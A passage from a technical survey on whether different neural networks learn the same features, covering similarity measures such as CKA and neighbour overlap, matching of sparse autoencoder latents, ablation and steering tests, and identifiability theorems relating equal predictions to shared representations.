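Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their criteria differ in strength. If two models have the same distances, they also rank all distances in the same order. The same order guarantees the same neighbours and the same spanning tree, but having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee the same spanning tree, or vice versa. The idealised argument for the platonic hypothesis predicts equal distances, the strongest criterion, but the main evidence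 for the hypothesis is neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

By this account, Koepke and colleagues made the test stricter by enlarging the collection, because a fixed number of nearest neighbours then lies within a shorter distance. Shi and colleagues found the same decline on captioned photographs. As the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell by roughly half for pairs of image models and hardly changed for language models that differed only in their random seed. Models of the same modality thus agree much better on the closest neighbours, so the stricter test shows a real difference.

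The spanning trees are weaker evidence of global agreement than they seem. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models that Shi and colleagues examined, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1.

Their most consequential objection concerns the calibration of CKA. With the inputs shuffled, the average CKA is

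√(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions along which a layer's activations vary. In the example with four texts, the two neurons' variances are in the ratio 4 to 1, so PR is (4 + 1)²/(4² + 1²) = 1.47. Dividing by 3 gives the 0.49 in the table.

This chance level differs between layers. If we calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, even if the highest real score comes from a different layer. Suppose a small model has a highest score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model has 0.55 and 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the larger model looks less similar after calibration although its raw score is higher.

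Shi and colleagues found this pattern in several families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over 17 image models:

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction in all four families. The search over layers could therefore explain why Gröger and colleagues saw the trend disappear. Shi and colleagues leave open whether models converge globally.

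These trends are fragile, however. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families include only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Image and language models clearly agree on neighbours more than chance would allow, but the evidence that this agreement grows with scale depends on how the activations are prepared.

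### Untrained networks and failed problems

Shuffling the inputs shows how similar two unrelated representations would look, but not whether the similarity results from training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared architecture.

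Comparisons of single units gave the opposite result. Dravid and colleagues found far fewer matching neurons in untrained language models than in trained ones, and the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues extracted from untrained vision models hardly matched. Two untrained networks can apparently arrange inputs similarly without having matching units, like A and its rotated copy. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence of shared learned features unless it exceeds the score of untrained networks with the same architectures.

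Usama and Chang also found that trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If similarity came from an accurate shared model of the world, we would expect models to be more alike on easy problems in every domain.

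Similarity also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer from which a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode their inputs similarly but produce their answers differently. These are raw scores on a few hundred problems, so chance similarity between wide layers may account for part of the higher values, but it can't easily explain such a large drop.

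A further experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model, while always guessing the more common outcome was right 62.9% of the time. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of the answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. This is weak evidence about correctness because the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, but it illustrates that two models can encode the same property without either relying on it much.

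### Do matched latents have the same geometry?

Most of these studies compare arrangements of inputs. Lan and colleagues applied similar measures to features, so their study most directly links whole-space similarity to matching single features. They paired SAE latents by their activations, then tested whether the paired latents' decoder directions were arranged similarly in the two activation spaces.

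For this test, the rows of the tables are latents instead of inputs. Suppose latents for Monday, Tuesday and anger in one model are matched with latents in another. RSA compares the distances among the three latents' directions in the first model with the distances among their matches' directions in the second. If Monday is close to Tuesday and far from anger in both models, the score is high, even if the models have different widths and their axes are unrelated.

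Lan and colleagues also used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It reduces each table to its main directions of variation, finds the linear combinations of these directions that correlate most strongly between the two tables, and averages the correlations. Unlike RSA, which requires similar relative distances, SVCCA allows the space to stretch along its main directions.

They compared these scores with the scores for random pairings of the same latents. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 for the matched pairs and 0.009 for random ones. RSA was 0.195 for the matched pairs and 0.0004 for random ones. The correspondence found by matching inputs therefore also appears in the latents' directions, which the pairing step didn't use. But the RSA score is low in absolute terms, so the latents' relative distances agree only loosely.

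Both scores describe only a minority of latents, because the filters for punctuation, top tokens and shared partners left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically about 20%. In a comparison of two Llama models, the filters left 7%, with an SVCCA of 0.3. Dropping punctuation and similar tokens raised the scores substantially, while dropping shared partners raised them slightly. The results are evidence that the clearest matches share a common geometry, but they can't be extended to the rest of the dictionary.

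Smaller groups of latents with related meanings gave similar results:

| Group | Models | Latents | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Time | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Emotions | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The result for countries in the Gemma models was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chance scores are higher for small groups, so the scores of 0.83 for 24 latents and 0.59 for 228 latents are not directly comparable.

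A high similarity score for a group of features doesn't show that each pair in it is matched correctly. If the matching had swapped the partners of the Monday and Tuesday features, the score would hardly change, because the two features' directions have similar distances to everything else. Strong individual matches also don't guarantee that the features are arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues report that sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

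### What would convergence imply for one feature?

Suppose the strongest form of convergence were true, and two models had exactly the same dot products on all inputs. Let X and Y be their tables of activations, and add columns of zeros to the narrower one if the widths differ. Equal dot products mean that XXᵀ = YYᵀ, and it follows that

Y = XR

for some rotation or reflection R. Rotating a direction along with the activations leaves its responses unchanged, so complete convergence would guarantee a counterpart for every feature that one can read along a direction.

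It would not guarantee that the counterpart is a neuron or an SAE latent, as A and its rotated copy show. It also wouldn't show which of the infinitely many directions are features. That requires another assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the platonic assumption, that all data come from one underlying space, from the assumption behind dictionary learning, that the representation in this space is sparse. Unlike similarity scores alone, sparsity can determine the individual directions under certain conditions.

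Partial convergence implies much less about single features. Suppose two models share 99 uncorrelated features with equal variance, and the first has one more feature with a hundredth of that variance. CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance, so the score is 0.9999995. The missing feature could be the one a researcher cares about most. The sample may also contain no inputs that activate a rare feature. If a feature is active on one caption in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,024 captions activates it.

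Even if two models arrange all inputs alike, similarity scores don't show what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the platonic hypothesis, arguing that methods based on covariance can't determine which of several possible contents a representation has.

A low score is equally inconclusive about a single feature. In the car example, an image model may give more weight to pose and a language model to make. If the captions mention both properties, both models could still encode both, as A and B both encode French and recipes. A car's nearest neighbours would differ between the models, but matching response profiles could still identify the feature for pose or make in each.

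## Can two features respond to the same inputs and still be different?

Matching response profiles can find shared features that a similarity score misses, but it can also pair different features. Different properties often occur in the same inputs, so a unit that detects one may respond just like a unit that detects the other. Even when two units detect the same property, their networks may use it differently.

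### French or accented letters?

Take a sample of 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are in French. Accented letters appear in 980 of the French sentences and in 20 of the others.

| | With accents | Without accents |
|---|---|---|
| French | 980 | 20 |
| Other languages | 20 | 8,980 |

One network has a unit whose activation is 1 on French sentences and 0 on the rest. Another network has a unit whose activation is 1 on sentences with accents and 0 on the rest. Each unit is active on 1,000 sentences, so its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Both are active on 980 sentences, so the product of their activations averages 0.098, and their correlation is

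(0.098 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.09 ≈ 0.98

This would pass even the threshold of 0.95 in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't expose the mistake, because the shuffled correlation is about 0 and the real one is far above it. Reading examples might not expose it either, because someone who reads 20 random sentences that activate the French unit has about a two-in-three chance of seeing accents in every one.

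A balanced set has 2,500 sentences in each cell of the table, so it includes many sentences like "Le chat dort sur la table", which is French without accents, and "We met at the café", which is English with one. On this set, each of the same two units is active on half of the sentences and both are active on a quarter, so their correlation is (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5)/0.25 = 0.

The same two units disagree on 40 sentences in the first sample and on 5,000 in the second because the mix of sentences changed. In principle, one could find those 40, but real units are noisy. Latents from two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model had an average best correlation of only 0.81. Few researchers would therefore take 40 disagreements in 10,000 as a sign that two units detect different things.

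### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind have long argued about a version of this puzzle. *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes it from Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. On a naive theory, a brain state represents dogs if dogs cause it. But a horse in poor light may cause the same state. We would like to call that a mistake, but on this theory the state could just as well represent "dog or horse in poor light". The state also correlates with the intermediate steps through which dogs cause it, such as a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina.

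A French unit is in the same position. Its response to "We met at the café" is an error if the unit represents French, but correct if it represents accents or "French or accented". A detector of "French or accented" would correlate with both of the other detectors at 0.99 in the first sample and at 0.58 in the balanced set. Better data can therefore rule out particular candidates, but a definition based purely on responses still can't count any response as an error, because whatever activates the unit becomes part of its feature. The paper's objection to the platonic hypothesis rests on this problem.

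### Top examples that change with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Neurons in BERT, an early transformer language model, and weighted combinations of those neurons can appear to encode one simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. They can also activate in different patterns on different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the problem partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to common corpora each covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

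The choice of corpus can cause comparisons between networks to miss real matches or find false ones. Descriptions written from different corpora can hide a match, as with the astronomy and computer science SAEs. Using one corpus for both networks prevents that error, but two different neurons can still look alike on that corpus.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argued that studying neurons that promote a particular next token and using a varied corpus both reduce the danger of the illusion. Its top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper conceded that a neuron's strongest activations could still be confined to one kind of text.

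An SAE latent can also look like a different feature when tested only on ordinary text. Ronge and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 latent described as "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Another latent, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, responds to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own. In ordinary text, "cup of" usually introduces a drink, so examples from a corpus give little reason to doubt the description.

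### Building inputs that separate the candidates

If two properties nearly always occur together in a corpus, a researcher can write inputs that have one without the other instead of relying on the corpus.

The simplest way to tell two such features apart is to use a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one property, such as "We met at the cafe" and "We met at the café". Another way is to edit an existing input. Stripping the accents from "L'été dernier" gives "L'ete dernier", which a French detector should still recognise but an accent detector should not. However, the model may split "ete" into different tokens than "été", so a drop in a unit's response wouldn't by itself prove that the unit detects accents.

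Both methods require a guess about which properties to separate. To avoid guessing, one can search for the input x on which two matched units u and v disagree most:

maximise (u(x) − v(x))²

with both units first scaled to the same mean and variance. For images, one can adjust the pixels step by step in whichever direction increases the disagreement. Text doesn't change in small steps, so the search has to try out different words, perhaps with a language model proposing them.

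In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) built separating inputs for single latents rather than for matched pairs. They looked for latents that respond more strongly to step-by-step solutions than to ordinary web text. Earlier studies had interpreted such latents as reasoning features, but step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "let". For the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they inserted a few of the tokens each latent responds to most strongly into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents responded noticeably more to the altered text.

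That count includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. With a minimum of 0.5, a few words can still activate 29% to 75% of the latents, depending on which of the three main models is tested.

Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, it guessed what pattern the latent detects, then wrote text that followed the pattern without reasoning and paraphrases of real reasoning that avoided the pattern. Text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given".

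The result of zero is partly due to how strict the test was. A capable model with up to ten rounds of attempts could probably find exceptions to most descriptions, including fairly good ones. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be distributed over many latents.

They have an explanation for why SAEs would pick up the accompanying words. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts. One is a fixed cue of size a, such as the direction for "wait". The other has typical size b and varies over m directions, because people can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. Even for an SAE that has a latent for each of these directions, a sparsity penalty of weight λ limits how much of the varying part remains. The expected squared size of what remains is at most

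b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / 2b

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared size. The varying part keeps at most 48% if m is 100 and at most 0.3% if m is 900.

The penalty would affect SAEs for two networks in the same way, so both might learn a latent for "wait". The two latents would match almost perfectly, and the match would be real, but it would be wrong to call them a shared reasoning feature.

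### What separating inputs cannot exclude

If topic and sentiment always change together in the available texts, those texts can't show which of the two a unit detects. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. An input designed to separate two explanations can rule out a candidate it was built to test, but not one that nobody thought of. Even with only ten yes-or-no properties, a fully balanced set of inputs has to cover 1,024 combinations.

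Some properties always occur together. Every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles, so no picture can distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. It's debatable whether the two detectors represent different features, but if we define features by the inputs they respond to, we have to count them as the same.

Two units from separate training runs never compute exactly the same function, so a strong enough search over optimised inputs will find some pattern of pixels on which they disagree. If that pattern looks like coloured noise, it is weak evidence about whether the units detect the same thing in photographs. Failing to find such a pattern is more informative, provided the search was good enough to separate units known to be different.

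### The same response with different effects

Suppose two networks each have a unit whose activation is 1 on all French text and 0 on everything else. In the first network, a later layer multiplies this activation by 2 and adds the result to the score for "le" as the next word. In the second, the corresponding weight is 0 because the later layer uses another unit to identify the language. The two units have the same activation on every input, but only the first affects its network's output.

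Real networks also encode some information that they don't use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found this in *Are All Neurons Created Equal?* by modifying individual neurons in BERT.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers can steer with it or remove its activation, which is called ablation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives the formulas for a language direction d of length 1. If h is the activation and μ is its mean, ablation computes

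h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

This sets the amount of d in every activation to its average and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Steering from one language towards another computes

h′ = h + αΔd

where Δ is the average difference between the two languages along d, and α is the strength.

Either change might disrupt the network just because it is large, so *Steering the Language Axis* repeats the intervention with random directions of the same size. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares removing latents that seem to signal a grammatical error with removing an equal number of random ones. It also checks for selectivity, since removing latents that really signal errors should change the model's preferences on ungrammatical sentences but barely affect well-formed ones.

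*LangFIR* (2026) ran a test of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, it removed the two most language-specific latents and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss rose substantially only for texts in that language, so these latents affect the model's predictions as well as responding to the language. Comparing the rise on French sentences with and without accented letters could show whether a French latent matters because of the language or its accents.

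English was an exception, as removing its latents had almost no effect in most layers. This is possibly because information about English is spread over many latents. A network may therefore use a property even when ablation has little effect. The second toy network, for example, uses the language of the text, but removing its French unit changes nothing. Strong effects from steering are also inconclusive. Joshi and colleagues point out that they show that changing the activation is enough to change the output, but not that the network normally produces the output that way.

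### Removing neurons that recur

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used ablation to test whether recurring neurons matter. They also compared five independently trained GPT-2 small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, running each on 5 million tokens. As in the earlier study of GPT-2, they counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% at the first checkpoint to 5.7% at the last, and more than 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

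They then set all the universal neurons to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. If Pₜ(x) is the probability of token x at position t before the change and Qₜ(x) is the probability afterwards, the KL divergence is

KL = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) log(Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x))

where |T| is the number of positions. It is zero if nothing changes. Removing the universal neurons shifted the predictions substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Removing all the other neurons had little effect.

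The second result is surprising because, taken literally, it means that GPT-2 small can lose about 94% of the neurons in these layers without much harm. It needs replication before anyone builds on it. The first result is easier to believe, and it suggests that recurring neurons are more than functionless by-products of the data.

But the experiment removed whole groups of neurons in each model and didn't compare the effect of a neuron with the effect of its match. KL divergence couldn't have shown that two matched neurons have the same effect, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose two networks give "le", "la" and "un" the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing a neuron changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one network and to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the other. The KL divergence is 0.12 in both cases, although one neuron was suppressing "la" and the other was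 suppressing "un".

### Intervening on the same latent in several models

Comparing the effects of matched units requires changing each unit in its own network and seeing which outputs change. Ognev and colleagues did this with the dictionary they had trained for four language models, and found that the tokens a latent promotes overlapped only modestly between models. They also scored each latent on how well it captures a pattern in the input and on how clearly it affects the output. Between models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. A latent with a clear effect on the output in one model therefore tends to have a clear effect in another, but there are many exceptions.

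Their steering test with 12 latents gave more similar results. Each model continued 16 fixed prompts, and language models judged the texts without knowing which ones came from steered models. Steering with a latent at the strength of its typical strong activation raised the rate at which the judges found the concept by 0.16 to 0.22, depending on the model. Steering at twice that strength raised the rate by 0.30 to 0.42 but made the texts less coherent. Steering with random latents of the same size changed the rate by at most 0.04.

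The latent for month names failed to steer any of the four models, which points to a mismatch between what the latent responds to and what it causes, rather than a difference between the models.

Ognev and colleagues conclude that "semantic transfer does not imply functional equivalence". They trained their latents to be shared, so the results are weaker evidence about latents matched after training two SAEs separately.

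A latent that passes a demanding search may not affect the model's behaviour either. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for SAE latents involved in translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and required that the same intervention change the model's behaviour across many languages. Of 22 latents that passed a strict discovery criterion, only one had robust causal effects.

When effects do differ, the cause may be the SAEs rather than the networks. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed latents that each detect a single token, using three families of SAEs and six language models. This generally lowered the token's score. But the same token's score could depend on its latent in one family of SAEs and hardly depend on it in another, even on the same language model. Anyone comparing effects between networks would therefore want SAEs trained in the same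 way.

Effects also vary within one network. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering can work differently from prompt to prompt, and sometimes pushes the output opposite to the intended direction. It proposes measuring how consistent a latent's effects are across contexts. If the effects are inconsistent within each network, we should expect low agreement between two networks, so that low agreement doesn't show that they use the feature differently.

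### Does use belong to a feature's identity?

Some researchers say that part of a network represents a concept only if the network uses that part. Ronge and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's definition, which requires that the part be active on instances of the concept and that manipulating it change the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to solve problems it could solve before. By this standard, the unused French unit in the second toy network doesn't represent French.

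*The Concept of Representation in ML* gives a philosophical reason for this view. Teleosemantic theories, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, answer the disjunction problem by tying what a state represents to its function. A state that evolved to help an animal respond to dogs represents dogs, so its response to a horse is an error. Neural networks didn't evolve, but Nicholas Shea argues that a system can also acquire such functions by learning from success and failure. What a state represents then depends partly on the later processes that use it. If later layers use a unit to predict French words, its response to "We met at the café" counts as a mistake, because that response makes the next prediction worse.

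Others define a feature without considering how the network uses it, as Joshi and colleagues do with their geometric definition. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons by the correlation of their responses, without requiring similar effects on the output. For some purposes, only the response matters. When Dravid and colleagues used matched neurons to select code for further training, the resulting model performed as well as one trained on correctly labelled code. Selecting code this way requires a reliable detector, whether or not the original network uses it.

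Separating the two questions also lets a researcher say that two networks both represent French but use it differently. If use were part of a feature's identity, the toy networks would have different features, and the researcher would have no easy way to express what they have in common. Including use would also be difficult in practice. A unit's effect depends on every layer after it, so two separately trained networks will hardly ever use a unit in exactly the same way. Requiring identical effects would mean that almost no feature recurs, and requiring only similar effects would need a threshold as arbitrary as the thresholds for similar responses.

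When comparing networks, it seems better to report a feature's responses to inputs separately from its effects on outputs. The case for considering effects is strongest when the responses don't settle what the feature represents, such as whether it represents French or accented letters. But effects can be ambiguous in the same way. A unit that promotes "été" could be promoting French words or accented letters. To tell which, one has to check whether it also promotes "le", which is French but has no accent, or the Spanish "está", which has an accent but isn't French.

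## When does agreement on inputs provably fix the feature?

Any finite test can miss an input on which two features differ. A proof can avoid this problem by assuming that two networks agree on every possible input and deriving what else they must share. Most of the relevant theorems assume agreement between the networks' outputs, which we can observe without knowing anything about their features.

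### Equal predictions and the final layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result. It applies to models that compute probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token. The vector f(x) is the activation in the final layer, and g(y) is a vector of the same length that the model has learned for y. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

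Suppose two models with M-dimensional final layers give the same probabilities for every input and output. For any two outputs a and b, the denominators are equal and cancel, which leaves

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Each pair of outputs therefore gives a direction in each model, and the two directions have identical responses on every input. If we take M pairs and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix G for the first model and G′ for the second, we get

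G f(x) = G′ f′(x)

f′(x) = G′⁻¹G f(x)

So a single matrix turns the first model's final activation into the second's on every input. The last step requires M pairs for which both G and G′ are invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Forming M independent differences requires at least M + 1 outputs.

For example, suppose the first model's final activation is (p, q), where p is 1 for French texts and q is 1 for recipes. The possible next tokens are "the", "le" and "sugar", with vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Relative to "the", the log-probability of "le" is 2p and that of "sugar" is q. The second model's activation is (p + q, q), and its vectors are (0, 0), (2, −2) and (0, 1). Its relative log-probability is 2(p + q) − 2q = 2p for "le" and q for "sugar", so the two models make the same predictions.

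Responses stay the same under a linear change of axes, so every direction in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same responses. This holds for the French direction, and also for a direction that measures 0.3 times French minus 5 times recipes. So we can't use equal predictions, or equal dot products, to determine which directions are features.

The theorem also covers only the final layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more linearly related across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the proof assumes models of equal width and these four have different widths.

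### Properties shared by all models with the same predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models of different widths and dropped the diversity condition. Part of the final activation may have no effect on the predictions, because it is at right angles to every difference g(a) − g(b). The vectors g can have ineffective parts too. With these parts removed, an invertible linear map again connects any two models that make the same predictions. The removed parts can differ between the models in any way. For example, if the first model had a third coordinate for astronomy and every token's vector had a zero there, the second model could encode astronomy along a curve or not at all.

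They then determined which linear properties all such models share. Their main example involves a text s followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if

P f(s + q) = P(A f(s) + a)

for every text s, where P keeps the part of the activation that matters for the answers. The matrix A and the vector a depend on the question but not on the text. A linear classifier that sees only f(s) can then reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if someone asked. Marconato and colleagues prove that this property holds in all models with the same predictions or in none, provided that it involves only parts of the activation that affect the predictions.

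This comes closer to identifying a single feature, because the question determines a direction. But a question about accented letters would determine another direction just as well, so whoever writes the question still decides what counts as a feature. The classifier also reproduces the model's answer whether or not it is correct.

Another property they study is parallelism, as when the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects predictions, the differences are parallel exactly when

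log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

for every text s and some constant β. Any two models with the same predictions must share this. The theorem doesn't guarantee parallelism in the whole space, yet researchers often find it there. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that training may favour some of the possible solutions over others.

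### What if predictions are only nearly equal?

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be nearly equal, as measured by KL divergence, without their final layers being nearly linearly related.

Their counterexample rearranges clusters of inputs. Suppose two image classifiers place six classes of images evenly around a circle of radius 1, but in different orders. Each class's vector g points towards that class's images.

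| Image | Position in A | Position in B | Response along A's cat direction | Response along B's cat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 60° | 120° | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Horse | 120° | 240° | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Truck | 180° | 60° | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ship | 240° | 300° | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plane | 300° | 180° | 0.5 | −1 |

No linear map turns A's activations into B's. In A, the activation for trucks is minus the activation for cats, and every linear map would preserve that relationship, but in B the two are only 60° apart.

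If the vectors g have length 18, both models give "cat" a probability of 99.98% on the cat image, and the KL divergence on that image is about 0.006. Making the vectors longer brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing any activation. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the models, which is 1 for linearly related activations, never exceeded 0.001.

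The guarantee fails because the original proof uses log-probability differences between all outputs, including very unlikely ones. On the cat image, A gives "dog" a log-probability 27 higher than "truck", while B gives it one 18 lower. KL divergence weights such disagreements by the outputs' probabilities, which here are at most about 1 in 8,000.

Whether the two cat directions in the example match depends on the criterion. Both respond most strongly to cats, but their correlation over the six images is −0.08, and no direction in B has a correlation above 0.17 with A's cat direction. A unit that subtracts 0.75 from the response and replaces negative results with zero would be active only on the cat image in either model, so two such units would match perfectly. The counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee for linear responses, but units with a threshold, such as SAE latents, might still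 match.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two real classifiers with two-dimensional final layers. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The classifiers performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

A stricter measure of agreement does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. If d² is the average squared distance between two models' lists of logits, they prove that

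average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their M directions of variation. A small KL divergence limits d² only if every output has at least some probability τ, and then only through

d² ≤ (4 log(τ)²/τ) · KL

With τ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a KL divergence of 0.001, this limit is about 2 × 10¹⁰, which is far too large to be useful.

The same paper reports that the difference matters in practice, based on an experiment in which student networks were trained to imitate a teacher that classified images of birds. A linear classifier could read an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest, from the teacher's final layer with 92% accuracy. In students trained with KL divergence, the accuracy was 6%, compared with 3% for guessing, although these students classified the birds slightly better than the teacher. In students trained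 to match the logits, it was 72% to 75%. A network can therefore lose a linearly readable feature while closely imitating another network's predictions.

These were small image models, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also note that separately trained models are often more similar than the theorems guarantee, and suggest that early training dynamics may be one reason.

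### Can outputs fix the inner layers?

Most features that researchers match across networks come from inner layers, where equal outputs guarantee even less. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) showed that the hidden layers of deep networks without activation functions can change continuously while the output stays the same. In the simplest case, a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, like those of the unused French unit in the earlier toy network, so the neuron can respond to anything without affecting the output.

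More can be proved for networks that use ReLU, because their output bends at the inputs where a neuron switches on. The locations of these bends give information about the neuron's weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that a network's function can determine all its weights, except for the order and scale of the neurons. When it does, every hidden neuron has an exact counterpart in any other network with the same architecture and function.

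The "most" in the title refers to architectures. Every plain ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two neurons per hidden layer has a region of such weights, but the region may not include the weights that training produces. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region where the function doesn't determine the weights even though no neuron is superfluous. Their theorem doesn't cover transformers, and it applies only when the two functions are exactly equal.

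Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that two training runs produce inner layers that differ by little more than a rotation, reflection or shift if training fixes the output and the later layers barely change distances between activations. When the later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is already 0.14 for L = 0.01, and it is 0.46 for L = 0.1.

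They then use independent component analysis (ICA) to look for directions in the rotated space whose responses are statistically independent and not normally distributed. If such directions exist, two runs should agree on them up to order and sign. Unlike equal predictions, this assumption singles out particular directions as features.

In a test on two seeds of Pythia-160M, however, ICA worked only partly. Nelson and colleagues measured the average mismatch as a fraction of the activations' overall spread. It was 0.219 when they could only reorder the coordinates and 0.150 with the best rotation fitted on shared inputs. ICA reduced the mismatch from 0.219 to 0.202, about a quarter of the rotation's improvement.

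### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) approach the problem through probability theory instead of network architecture. They consider two models that make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables. (They call these variables latents, which are unrelated to SAE latents.) Their theorem gives the conditions under which a hidden variable in one model can always be computed from the other model's hidden variables.

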